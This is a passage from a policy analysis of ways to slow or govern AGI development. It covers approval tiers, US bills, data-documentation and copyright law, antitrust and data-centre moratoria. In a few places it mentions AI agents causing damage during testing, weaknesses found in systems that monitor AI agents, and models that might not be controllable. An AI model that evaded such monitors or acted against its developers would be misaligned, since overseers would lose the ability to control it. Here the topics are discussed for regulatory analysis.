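Aguirre proposes nearly the same institution from a different starting point. He would have national authorities sort AI systems by how many of three properties they have in a strong form: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may include an approved safety case |
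| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and proof of other features such as a permanent off switch |
| 4 | Any model above his compute caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Like the AI Now Institute, Aguirre would require developers to make the case for approval and would let a public authority refuse it. Both want independent audits to inform the decision. The institute would have the authority check whether a product works as advertised, but Aguirre does not ask for this. The institute also concentrates on products entering the market, whereas Aguirre wants the most dangerous systems to require approval before anyone trains them.

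The FDA comparison supports Aguirre, because the FDA intervenes before the first human trial, not only before sale. METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release and that testing before deployment is an inadequate framework for managing AI risk. For example, an agent with access to a company's network can do damage while the company is still testing it.

Aguirre's tiers are hard to apply in practice because a regulator has to know a system's tier before training, but its abilities appear during training. A developer could honestly register a model as strong in two properties and later discover that it was strong in all three. Anyone can calculate planned compute in advance, but only the top tier depends on it.

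His examples would also put MuZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2019 that learned chess, Go and video games, under stricter rules than GPT-4, although MuZero can do far less harm. GPT-4 is strong only in generality, so it belongs in tier 1. MuZero is among his examples of both strong generality and strong intelligence, so it would need registration before training and independent audits before release. A regulator would need to define the three properties much more precisely, probably by naming the dangerous things a system could do.

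Today's leading models probably belong in tier 3, so their developers would need approval to train successors. Before training, though, the authority would approve only a plan. A competent company could write a good plan for securing its weights and monitoring the model, and the authority could reasonably accept it without knowing whether the finished model would be controllable. The developer would face a harder test at release, after the model exists.

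### What the American proposals could block

Hashim and colleagues compared three bills before the US Congress: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies.

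The MONITOR Act comes closest to the FDA's approval process, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would also provide for evaluations and let officials block a model, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. Officials who wanted to block a model would have to defend their judgement without being able to cite a rule that the developer had clearly broken.

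Anthropic drafted a weaker alternative and circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Under this draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic later called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

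| Proposal | What it could stop | What has to happen first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aguirre's tier 3 | Training, and later release | Nothing; the developer must wait for approval |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Nothing; the developer must wait for approval |
| FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model | The government decides to block it |
| Anthropic's draft | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The government proves its case in court |

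If a regulator had received METR's full report in November, it would almost certainly have lost in court under Anthropic's draft, because research that goes twice as fast is not an imminent catastrophe and METR had judged the risk from the July models to be low. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator might have refused to approve the next model until Anthropic explained how it would keep control of faster research. Only Aguirre's scheme would have given the regulator a say before Anthropic trained that model.

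Requiring a catastrophe to be "imminent" is especially awkward for AI, because by the time officials could prove that a model was about to cause one, it might already be running on thousands of machines. The requirement would work better for a model that had begun attacking power grids than for one that was slowly making its developers dependent on it.

### Whether approval would amount to a ban

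Some people expect an approval regime to stop AGI without forbidding it. Systems without a defined scope are hard to test, and nobody can yet guarantee that people could control a highly capable agent. An honest auditor would have to admit this, so every application to release AGI would fail.

That would be true if the law required a guarantee. Aguirre's tier 3 comes close, since the developer must guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. But the government would choose that level, and a regulator would choose what evidence to accept.

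If the authorised risk were one major disaster in 10,000 years of operation, no developer could pass by testing alone. By the usual statistical rule, a developer would need about 30,000 years of trouble-free, representative operation to show with 95 percent confidence that a system met this limit. Running a thousand copies for 30 years would not be enough, because the copies would share the same flaws and might all fail on the same day.

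Aviation regulators have long had to approve software that testing alone cannot prove safe. They expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that nobody could demonstrate this for software by testing, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Regulators still approved computer-controlled aircraft, using a standard that a careful company could meet. It relied on evidence about how the software was made, such as reviews of the requirements and proof that tests had covered every part of the code.

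Requiring approval before release has worked well for aircraft overall, but it depends on independent checking. The US regulator left much of the approval of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and faulty flight-control software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

Legislators could treat AGI the same way by requiring strong computer security, constant monitoring, an off switch and attacks by outside testers, and approving any developer that did all this competently. The largest companies already do some of this. Such a law would make AGI safer and probably delay it, but would not prevent it.

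The analogy with aircraft is weaker than it looks, because engineers understand why a well-built flight control program works. They specify what it should do and can trace each line of code to a requirement. Nobody can do this with the weights of a large neural network. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed every required step and still have little idea whether the resulting system was controllable.

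METR's reviews provide some direct evidence about what an honest auditor would do. METR twice agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low. The models it reviewed were already general and fairly autonomous, so generality alone did not rule out approval. In the February case, METR relied on signs that the model was not capable enough to do the research. An auditor could not say this of AGI, which by definition can do such work. The developer would instead have to show that the system would not misuse its abilities or that people could stop it if it did. The evidence for that is not strong at present. According to METR's list of posts, its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic in March 2026 and inside OpenAI in October.

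An honest auditor who applied a demanding standard would probably refuse to approve AGI today. But the refusal would last only while the standard stayed in force, and developers would press the government to relax it, pointing to cures the public was missing and rivals who were catching up.

Political pressure can also block approval. The EU's scientific advisers have found several genetically modified crops safe to grow, but in 2025 European farmers could still grow only one commercially, a type of maize first approved in 1998. The approval process acted almost as a ban because many governments did not want the crops and had the power to refuse them.

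A legislature that wanted an approval requirement to prevent AGI would have to set the standard in the statute rather than leave it to an agency. The statute would have to require developers to prove, before training a system, that they could control it. The agency then could not approve a system just because its developer had followed good practice, and developers would have to win a legislative vote to change these terms.

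## Documentation of training data and control over its use

Ethics critics also want rules that apply before audits or approval, while a developer is still collecting training text. A duty to document that text limits development only if the law also forbids training on data that has no record, or whose record shows that the owners never agreed to its use.

### What a datasheet records

Manufacturers supply electronic components with a datasheet that lists their characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that people who create datasets do the same. Their questions cover, among other things:

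- source: who made the dataset, who paid for it and how they obtained each item;
- consent: whether the people in the data knew about the collection and agreed to it, and whether they can change their minds;
- contents: what the items are, how many there are, what is missing, and which are confidential or sensitive;
- suitable uses: what people have used the data for, and what they should not use it for.

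Datasheets were proposed as a voluntary practice, mainly to make creators think about their datasets and help users choose among them. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. They also acknowledge that it may expose its maker to legal risk, which gives a company with doubtful data a reason to be vague. When they tried the questions on product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions that were grouped together.

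*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations admit a training dataset to their registry only if it has a datasheet. This rule limits the amount of training data a company can use to what it can document.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, had already applied this idea to language models. They warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect datasets that are undocumented and too large to document later. They recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting no more data than the budget covers.

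How tight this limit is depends on how thorough the documentation must be. A large training set might hold 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 375,000 years to read it. At $20 an hour, the reading would cost $15 billion, which is far more than anyone spent on a language model in 2021, but the largest companies could afford it now. A cheap AI model could do it for $1.5 million, at ten cents per million tokens, though Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because it would spare creators the thinking. Consent is much harder to document than contents, because neither a person nor a model can tell from a web page whether its author would agree to its use for training.

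### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the six-page template that the AI Office issued in July 2025. The template has sections on the model, its data sources (public and private datasets, scraped websites, users and other models), and how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and illegal material. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

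Few companies complied before enforcement began in August 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively but had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Two of them belong to the AI Accountability Lab, whose public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one.

Most of the summaries reveal little. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, without specifying which version, so outsiders could not look up the pages. On the tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 gets a C and a D+. The best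 grades mostly go to small European developers that train on open data. The lab designed the grading and wants fuller disclosure, so others might grade less harshly, but failing to list the websites is a clear omission. According to the tracker, the AI Office is investigating.

Even a perfect summary would leave the developer free to train, and would mainly tell the owners of the copied pages whom to sue.

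California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, similarly requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate size, and whether the data are copyrighted, personal, purchased or synthetic. They don't have to list individual works or get anyone's approval. Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that compliance would reveal trade secrets.

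A stricter Californian bill, AB 412, would make developers identify the registered copyrighted works they used. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that nobody could comply, because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works and some owners can register without showing the work to the public. Mullin also expects the bill to strengthen the largest companies.

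Bender and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that a developer that cannot find out whose work it has copied has copied too much. A law that strictly required a record that developers cannot produce would in effect ban training on the open web. AB 412 comes closer to this than either law in force.

### Copyright rulings and the Anthropic settlement

Copyright law could also provide the missing prohibition, but so far courts have mostly let training continue. American courts ask whether the copying was "fair use", which needs no permission. In June 2025, the federal judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* decided that training on books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of more than seven million pirated books was not.

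Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs, who were writers, had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales, but suggested that better-prepared writers would often win. In February 2025, a court had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which copied a rival's legal summaries to build its own search tool. The tool was not a general model, and Ross appealed.

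*AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026), a November 2026 overview, still lists *Bartz* and *Ross* as the US decisions on opposite sides. It reports mixed results elsewhere too. Training counted as fair dealing in an Indian case against OpenAI and as permitted text and data mining in an EU case against Google, though Google's outputs may still infringe. A German court held that OpenAI infringed copyright by storing song lyrics inside its model, but a British court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it stores no copies of the works. This disagreement could matter a great deal because a court that considers a model an illegal copy has a reason to order its destruction.

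Anthropic settled the *Bartz* lawsuit in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models.

The settlement was large for a copyright case but small relative to Anthropic's finances. Anthropic raised $13 billion in the same month, and in November 2025 announced plans to spend $50 billion on American data centres. The settlement equals 3 percent of that planned spending and less than a thousandth of Anthropic's value after its first day on the stock market. Losing at trial could have cost much more, because US law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. For 480,000 books, that comes to $72 billion, about 40 percent of the company's value at the time.

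The lawful alternative of buying seven million second-hand books at $20 each would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. While the *Bartz* ruling stands, developers have a strong reason to buy the books they train on but little reason to train on fewer of them.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has made companies delete models, a harsher remedy than damages. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models trained on customers' photos without proper consent. In 2022 it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete algorithms built with data the company had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete customers' facial images and any models derived from them.

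A company can treat a fine as a cost of business, but deletion takes away what it gained by breaking the rules. The *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI also seeks the destruction of models trained on the newspaper's articles.

All three FTC orders concerned narrow systems, and no regulator has made a company delete a leading general model. Such an order would be expensive, since customers would lose the products they had built on the model. But the developer would keep its chips, code and staff, and could train a replacement on lawful copies. If retraining took three months, the order would delay the company by about three months plus the time needed to replace the data. Nobody could recall weights that the company had already published. The FTC is unlikely to issue such an order soon, because the Trump administration told it in the July 2025 AI plan to review past orders that might burden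 AI innovation.

### Refusing permission

Data owners can keep some control over how their data is used by refusing to license it. *Frugal AI* (Gebru, 2026) describes how Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathers recordings from people who want to revive the Māori language and builds language tools for them. When an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused because its work has to serve Māori people first, and because outsiders had beaten the language out of its members' grandparents and now wanted to sell it back "as a service".

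The refusal kept the recordings under the community's control, and Te Hiku remains Gebru's example of how to build a tool with a clear purpose. But general models still include Māori, since OpenAI trained its 2022 speech model, Whisper, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web.

General models can usually do without any one source. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing otherwise identical 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without websites that blocked AI crawlers. Leaving those sites out removed 8 percent of the tokens. The model trained without them averaged 42.8 percent on ten general tests, compared with 42.5 percent for the model trained on everything. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well made almost no difference, probably because other sites repeat the news.

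The same researchers did find losses in biomedicine, where major publishers had opted out. Opt-outs may therefore harm a specialised medical model, the kind of system the critics want, more than a general assistant.

The EU's copyright rules let companies mine text unless the owner opts out. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends this as more balanced than requiring a licence for every item. The opt-out rule is also easier for developers. A law that treated an owner's silence as a refusal would restrict general models much more.

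### How scarce data limits scale

A 2022 study by DeepMind found that developers got the best results from a given amount of compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. If *D* is the number of tokens available, the usual formula for training compute then gives

balanced training compute ≈ 6 × (*D* ÷ 20) × *D* = 0.3 × *D*<sup>2</sup>

With half the data, a developer can make good use of only a quarter of the compute. By this formula, honouring the opt-outs that Fan and colleagues measured would reduce usable compute by about 15 percent. An opt-in rule would reduce it far more, because open collections are so much smaller than the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 100 trillion tokens and Common Corpus, a large collection meant to contain no proprietary text, at 2 trillion. The shortage is worse in languages other than English.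 The largest openly licensed collection of German text, which Gienapp and Schlatt (2025) assembled in *The German Commons*, holds only 155 billion tokens.

| Collection | What it includes | Tokens | Balanced training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Commons | Openly licensed German text | 0.155 trillion | 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP |
| Common Corpus | Open and public-domain text in many languages | 2 trillion | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
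| Training set of Apertus, a Swiss model | Web text without opted-out sites | 15 trillion | 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Common Crawl | Web text, before filtering | Over 100 trillion | Over 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

On these figures, a developer limited to Common Corpus would reach the point of balance at about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is also the strictest compute cap anyone has proposed. But this data limit is less firm than a cap. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that models learn almost as much from up to four passes over the same text as from new text, which would raise the figure to about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer can also train a model larger than the balanced size and accept diminishing returns.

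### Models trained only on permitted text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tested how good a model could be if it learned only from public domain or openly licensed text. They gathered 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, software and transcripts of more than a million videos. This took two years, according to an announcement, also titled *The Common Pile v0.1*, from EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the project.

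Checking permission was difficult because people often repost copyrighted work under a false open licence. The team dropped several well-known sources for this reason. For web pages, a program searched for Creative Commons notices, then people checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand because a notice might apply only to one picture.

The team first trained small models on several datasets, using 28 billion tokens from each. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three other open collections in every test. A model trained on FineWeb, a filtered set of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests, but the Common Pile model did best on school and university exam questions. The Common Pile model did significantly worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because its training data contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

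The researchers then trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, called Comma:

- The model trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models of similar size and training budget on more than half the tests, and by a wide margin in programming.
- The model trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Meta's Llama 2 of 2023. It went over some sources as many as 16 times, so a better mixture of data might have improved it.

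Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both Comma models on most tests. The larger Comma run used about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly 6,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The experiment shows that permitted text can produce a general model that is fairly good by 2023 standards. Requiring permission does not make a model narrow, since both Comma models could answer exam questions and write programs.

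A later dataset, *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025), narrowed the gap with less text. Its 211 billion tokens combine permitted text, government documents and a large amount of synthetic data. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on it came close to models trained on leading web datasets and was especially good at mathematics and programming. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) found that MixtureVitae ranked near the bottom for the smallest models compared and rose in the ranking as model size increased. But the gaps between conventional datasets also widened with size, so results from small models are a poor guide to results from leading ones.

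Apertus, built by Swiss universities and a national supercomputing centre, is much larger. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They removed sites that had opted out by January 2025, including from older copies of the web. The model performed about as well as the best models with fully public data and code. In July, the supercomputing centre announced version 1.5, which added images, audio and a reasoning mode (CSCS, 2026). Ibrahim (*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026) reports that Apertus is catching up with its rivals but remains weak on key tasks.

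Apertus doesn't show that an opt-in rule would allow training on this scale, because most of the people who wrote its training data never gave permission and simply didn't object.

### Buying or generating more data

Developers could license works that they may not use without permission. *AI Licensing* (2025), a list kept by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, records a growing number of such deals. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal that paid $5,000 per book for a three-year license, shared between author and publisher. If a book has 130,000 tokens, a trillion tokens would cost about $38 billion at that price. Most web pages would presumably be far cheaper, but a developer would have to find and pay millions of owners.

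*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, argues that individual licences can never cover most training content, and that existing deals are between the largest developers and the largest content owners. It proposes a collective payment tied to training. This would be fairer to small creators, but it would remove a limit on training, since a company that paid could go on using the data.

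Synthetic data is a more serious way around a permission rule. A company could have an existing model rewrite the web and then train on the result, unless the rule traced data back through earlier models, as Aguirre's compute count does. Nguyen and colleagues used only synthetic data that permissively licensed models had generated from permitted material. But a licence to use a model does not mean its developer had permission for the training data, and most such models learned from ordinary web text. Kandpal and colleagues left out synthetic text altogether, because it is legally unsettled whether a model trained on unlicensed data can produce openly licensed text.

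Some synthetic data needs no human author. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games. Language models can practise in a similar way on programming and mathematics, where software can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid. A model learns little from this practice until some of its attempts succeed, so it has to be reasonably capable at the start. Comma's results suggest that training on permitted text could produce a model that is good enough to start with in programming. Nobody has published a test of how capable such a model could become through practice with a leading company's compute.

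This limits what safety advocates could gain from a permission rule. Comma was weakest on everyday life, where open text is scarce, and strongest on science and programming, where it is plentiful. Programming is also one of the easiest subjects for an AI system to practise without human data, and one of the abilities it would most need to speed up AI research.

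## Antitrust and limits on data-centre construction

A company can get round a rule about data by buying more data, and the largest AI companies can afford a lot of it. Two other remedies would leave them with less money or fewer computers. Antitrust law could break up the companies or cut the financial ties between them, and a moratorium could stop them from building data centres.

### Why critics blame a few companies

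Amazon, Google and Microsoft own much of the world's cloud capacity, hold vast amounts of data and already sell to most of the customers an AI company would want. Chip making is even more concentrated. The AI Now Institute argues that the push for bigger models has entrenched the companies that already controlled data and computing power, and that the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for more of both. On this view, separating cloud companies from AI developers would deprive the developers of their cheapest compute and give the cloud companies much less reason to fund them.

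The best evidence about these ties comes from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based partly on confidential documents. It covers Microsoft's reported $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI, and Amazon's $8 billion and Google's $2.55 billion investments in Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares, part of the developers' revenue and, to varying degrees, exclusive rights and a say in decisions. The developers got discounted computing and had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud.

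This circular spending makes an investment cheaper than it looks. Suppose a cloud company invests $8 billion in a developer, which spends $6 billion of it on the company's cloud, and the service costs $3 billion to provide. The cloud company gets $8 billion of shares for a net cost of $5 billion. An investor without a cloud business would pay the full $8 billion.

One company told the FTC that only a few developers could go beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to stay ahead. A cloud company employee complained in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips. The FTC report supports the critics' description of the industry, but it does not find that anyone broke the law.

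In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru says that when Meta announced a model that translated 200 languages, investors told small African language companies to close. She wants such groups to share data and machines. Her institute calculated that a $400,000 computer cluster would replace almost $2 million a year of cloud services. Sharing resources would help people build specialised tools, but it would not stop anyone else from building AGI.

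### What competition authorities have done

Authorities have four main tools:

| Tool | Use so far | Probable effect on the largest training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking mergers and partnerships | No authority is known to have undone any of the three partnerships | Less money for developers that depend on a partner |
| Separating cloud companies from AI | A broader US bill of 2021 did not pass | Dearer compute, which developers could still rent |
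| Access duties | Google must share search data; EU duties for two cloud companies begin in 2027 | Little direct effect, and some help for rivals |
| Break-up | US judges refused it in both Google cases | Smaller budgets, more rivals |

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed all three partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and found that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules. Merger law was designed for one company buying another, so a minority stake combined with a cloud contract can fall outside it.

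The American case against Google's search monopoly came closer to affecting AI. The Department of Justice at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), Anthropic objected in February 2025 that a sale would reduce its market value and its ability to compete in the "tight race at the AI frontier". In March the department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of future investments. It chose not to take money away from a leading developer partly because doing so might have weakened competition in AI.

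The judge then declined even to make Google report its investments. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that the judge also declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, because the law requires great caution about break-ups and Google had earned part of its dominance lawfully. Instead, Google must share some search data with qualified competitors and may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app.

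In September 2026, a second judge refused to break up Google's advertising business. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, criticises both decisions and notes that the competition Google now faces from AI influenced the judge in the search case. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases.

Both sides have appealed in the search case, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. That is more than six years after the government filed the case in October 2020. If the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year, it increases more than 15,000-fold in six years. A break-up that took as long would come too late to affect the next few generations of models.

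A law requiring separation could work faster because nobody would have to prove that a company had abused its position. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021 would have barred the largest online platforms from owning certain businesses that depend on them. The Congressional Research Service says this approach is easier to administer than case-by-case rules, but more likely to forbid harmless or useful arrangements.

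European regulators have concentrated on making it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that both have six months to comply with duties such as letting customers move their data, and face fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover if they don't. The Commission is still investigating whether the act suits cloud services.

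Britain's competition authority reached the same conclusion in its cloud market investigation (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). In October 2026 it said that Amazon and Microsoft had cut their charges for switching but should do more, and it proposed tougher rules for Microsoft's business software (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*).

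### Whether any of this reduced spending

There is no sign that these actions reduced spending on frontier training. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $52 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, the year a judge ruled that Google had an illegal search monopoly, and about $91 billion in 2025. Its spending might have grown even more without the lawsuits.

Looser ties between companies have sometimes brought developers more compute. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new cloud business before anyone else, and within a week OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In November Anthropic, which Amazon and Google already partly owned, agreed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Competition authorities generally want customers to be free to choose among suppliers in this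 way.

Full separation would go further, but it would leave the chips in place. If Google had to sell its AI laboratory, the laboratory could rent the same chips from Google at the market price, and Google would have a strong reason to rent them out. The laboratory would lose its discount and access to Google's advertising profits. That would matter a lot to a company that cannot raise money elsewhere, but less to a developer like Anthropic, which can now sell shares to the public.

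### Fewer resources against harder racing

A break-up has two opposing effects. Each new company is smaller, so it can afford less, but it also has more rivals to beat. A standard economic model of contests, published by Gordon Tullock in 1980, shows how these combine. Suppose *n* identical companies compete for a prize worth *V*, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each raises its spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings, which gives

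spending per company = *V* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*<sup>2</sup>

| Number of companies | Spending per company | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% of the prize |
| 3 | 22% | 67% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% |

In the model, a break-up that turned three companies into ten would cut each company's spending by about 60 percent but raise total spending by about a third. The critics would reply that separation also shrinks the prize, since a company with no cloud business or advertising network gains less from winning. In the same model, total spending falls only if the prize shrinks by more than about a quarter.

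The largest training run matters more than total spending for a capability that depends on scale. If each company's largest run shrank in proportion to its spending, that run would use about 40% as much compute. Better algorithms would make up for this in about ten months if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and in about five if it falls tenfold. To delay the capability by two years in the threefold case, the break-up would have to cut the largest runs to about a ninth of their size.

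The model leaves out safety, which is the main concern of *Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the paper's model, teams can gain speed by skimping on precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Adding teams always increases the danger if every team knows all the teams' abilities, or if none knows even its own. If each team knows only its own ability, extra teams still increase the danger when taking risks matters more than skill, but reduce it when skill matters much more. Teams also take more risks when they know more about one another's progress, which is a difficulty for people who want more transparency.

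The evidence from AI companies is anecdotal but mostly supports the same conclusion. Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but kept it from the public, partly out of concern for the company's reputation. It announced a public chatbot about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety policy that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

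Research on other industries also suggests that competition can weaken safety checks. In 2013 Victor Bennett and colleagues reported that garages in New York State were more likely to pass cars in emissions tests when they had more competitors nearby. Customers wanted a pass and could go elsewhere. AI customers do care whether a product works, so competition might improve everyday reliability. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who were not customers.

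Competition can also speed up the technology. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that innovation in American telecommunications increased after the government broke up the Bell telephone company in 1984. Such results, which supporters of antitrust usually cite in its favour, should worry someone who wants to prevent AGI.

A government that wants to supervise AI might therefore prefer a few large companies, because it would have fewer laboratories to inspect and their data centres would be too big to hide. But large companies also have more power to weaken the rules, and AI Now would say that this matters more than making inspection easier. Which side is right depends partly on the rules the government is likely to adopt. A strictly enforced compute cap works better with few developers, but if the government is unlikely to pass one, not breaking up the companies mostly preserves their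 influence.

### Competition law and agreements to slow down

If a few companies dominate, they might agree to slow down, but in the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to train larger models for a year would limit what they could offer customers, as a cartel does. Anyone who lost money because of an unlawful agreement could sue for three times the loss.

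Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society said, low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not justify its ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to a pause because racing was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

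There is good reason for this strictness, because companies that are allowed to agree to slow a technology can also agree to slow its safety features, or pause only while their existing products are selling well. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

Competition law does not prevent a company from slowing down alone. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run raised no antitrust problem, but it might have if Anthropic had first got OpenAI to promise to do the same. Competition law also allows companies to lobby together for a law that would make everyone pause.

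Researchers and lawyers have suggested several ways to allow more cooperation between developers. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing", in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop similar work. They identified antitrust law as a major obstacle to a private agreement. In one version of the proposal, all the developers would use the same auditor. In another, the law would require them to pause, which avoids most of the antitrust problem because the companies would be obeying the state instead of agreeing with each other.

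The US government could also use the existing Defense Production Act, which lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Alternatively, companies can ask the Department of Justice to state in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer would not stop private lawsuits. An exemption with published terms, an end date and a government official at the meetings would be harder to abuse than a general permission to cooperate on "safety".

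None of these changes would force an unwilling company to pause, and a company that stayed out of a pause could gain customers while the others waited.

### Moratoria on new data centres

Opposition to data centres has grown much faster than support for breaking up their owners. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental and community groups asked Congress for a national moratorium, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for one that month. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill, which has not become law, to stop construction of AI data centres until national safeguards are in place.

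Most of the action on data centres has been in states and towns. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports a tracker's count of almost 400 new data-centre bills in the year to August, nearly all in state legislatures. Of these, 11 percent offered or increased incentives for data centres, compared with about a third of the bills in an earlier count. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that in most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause construction by August.

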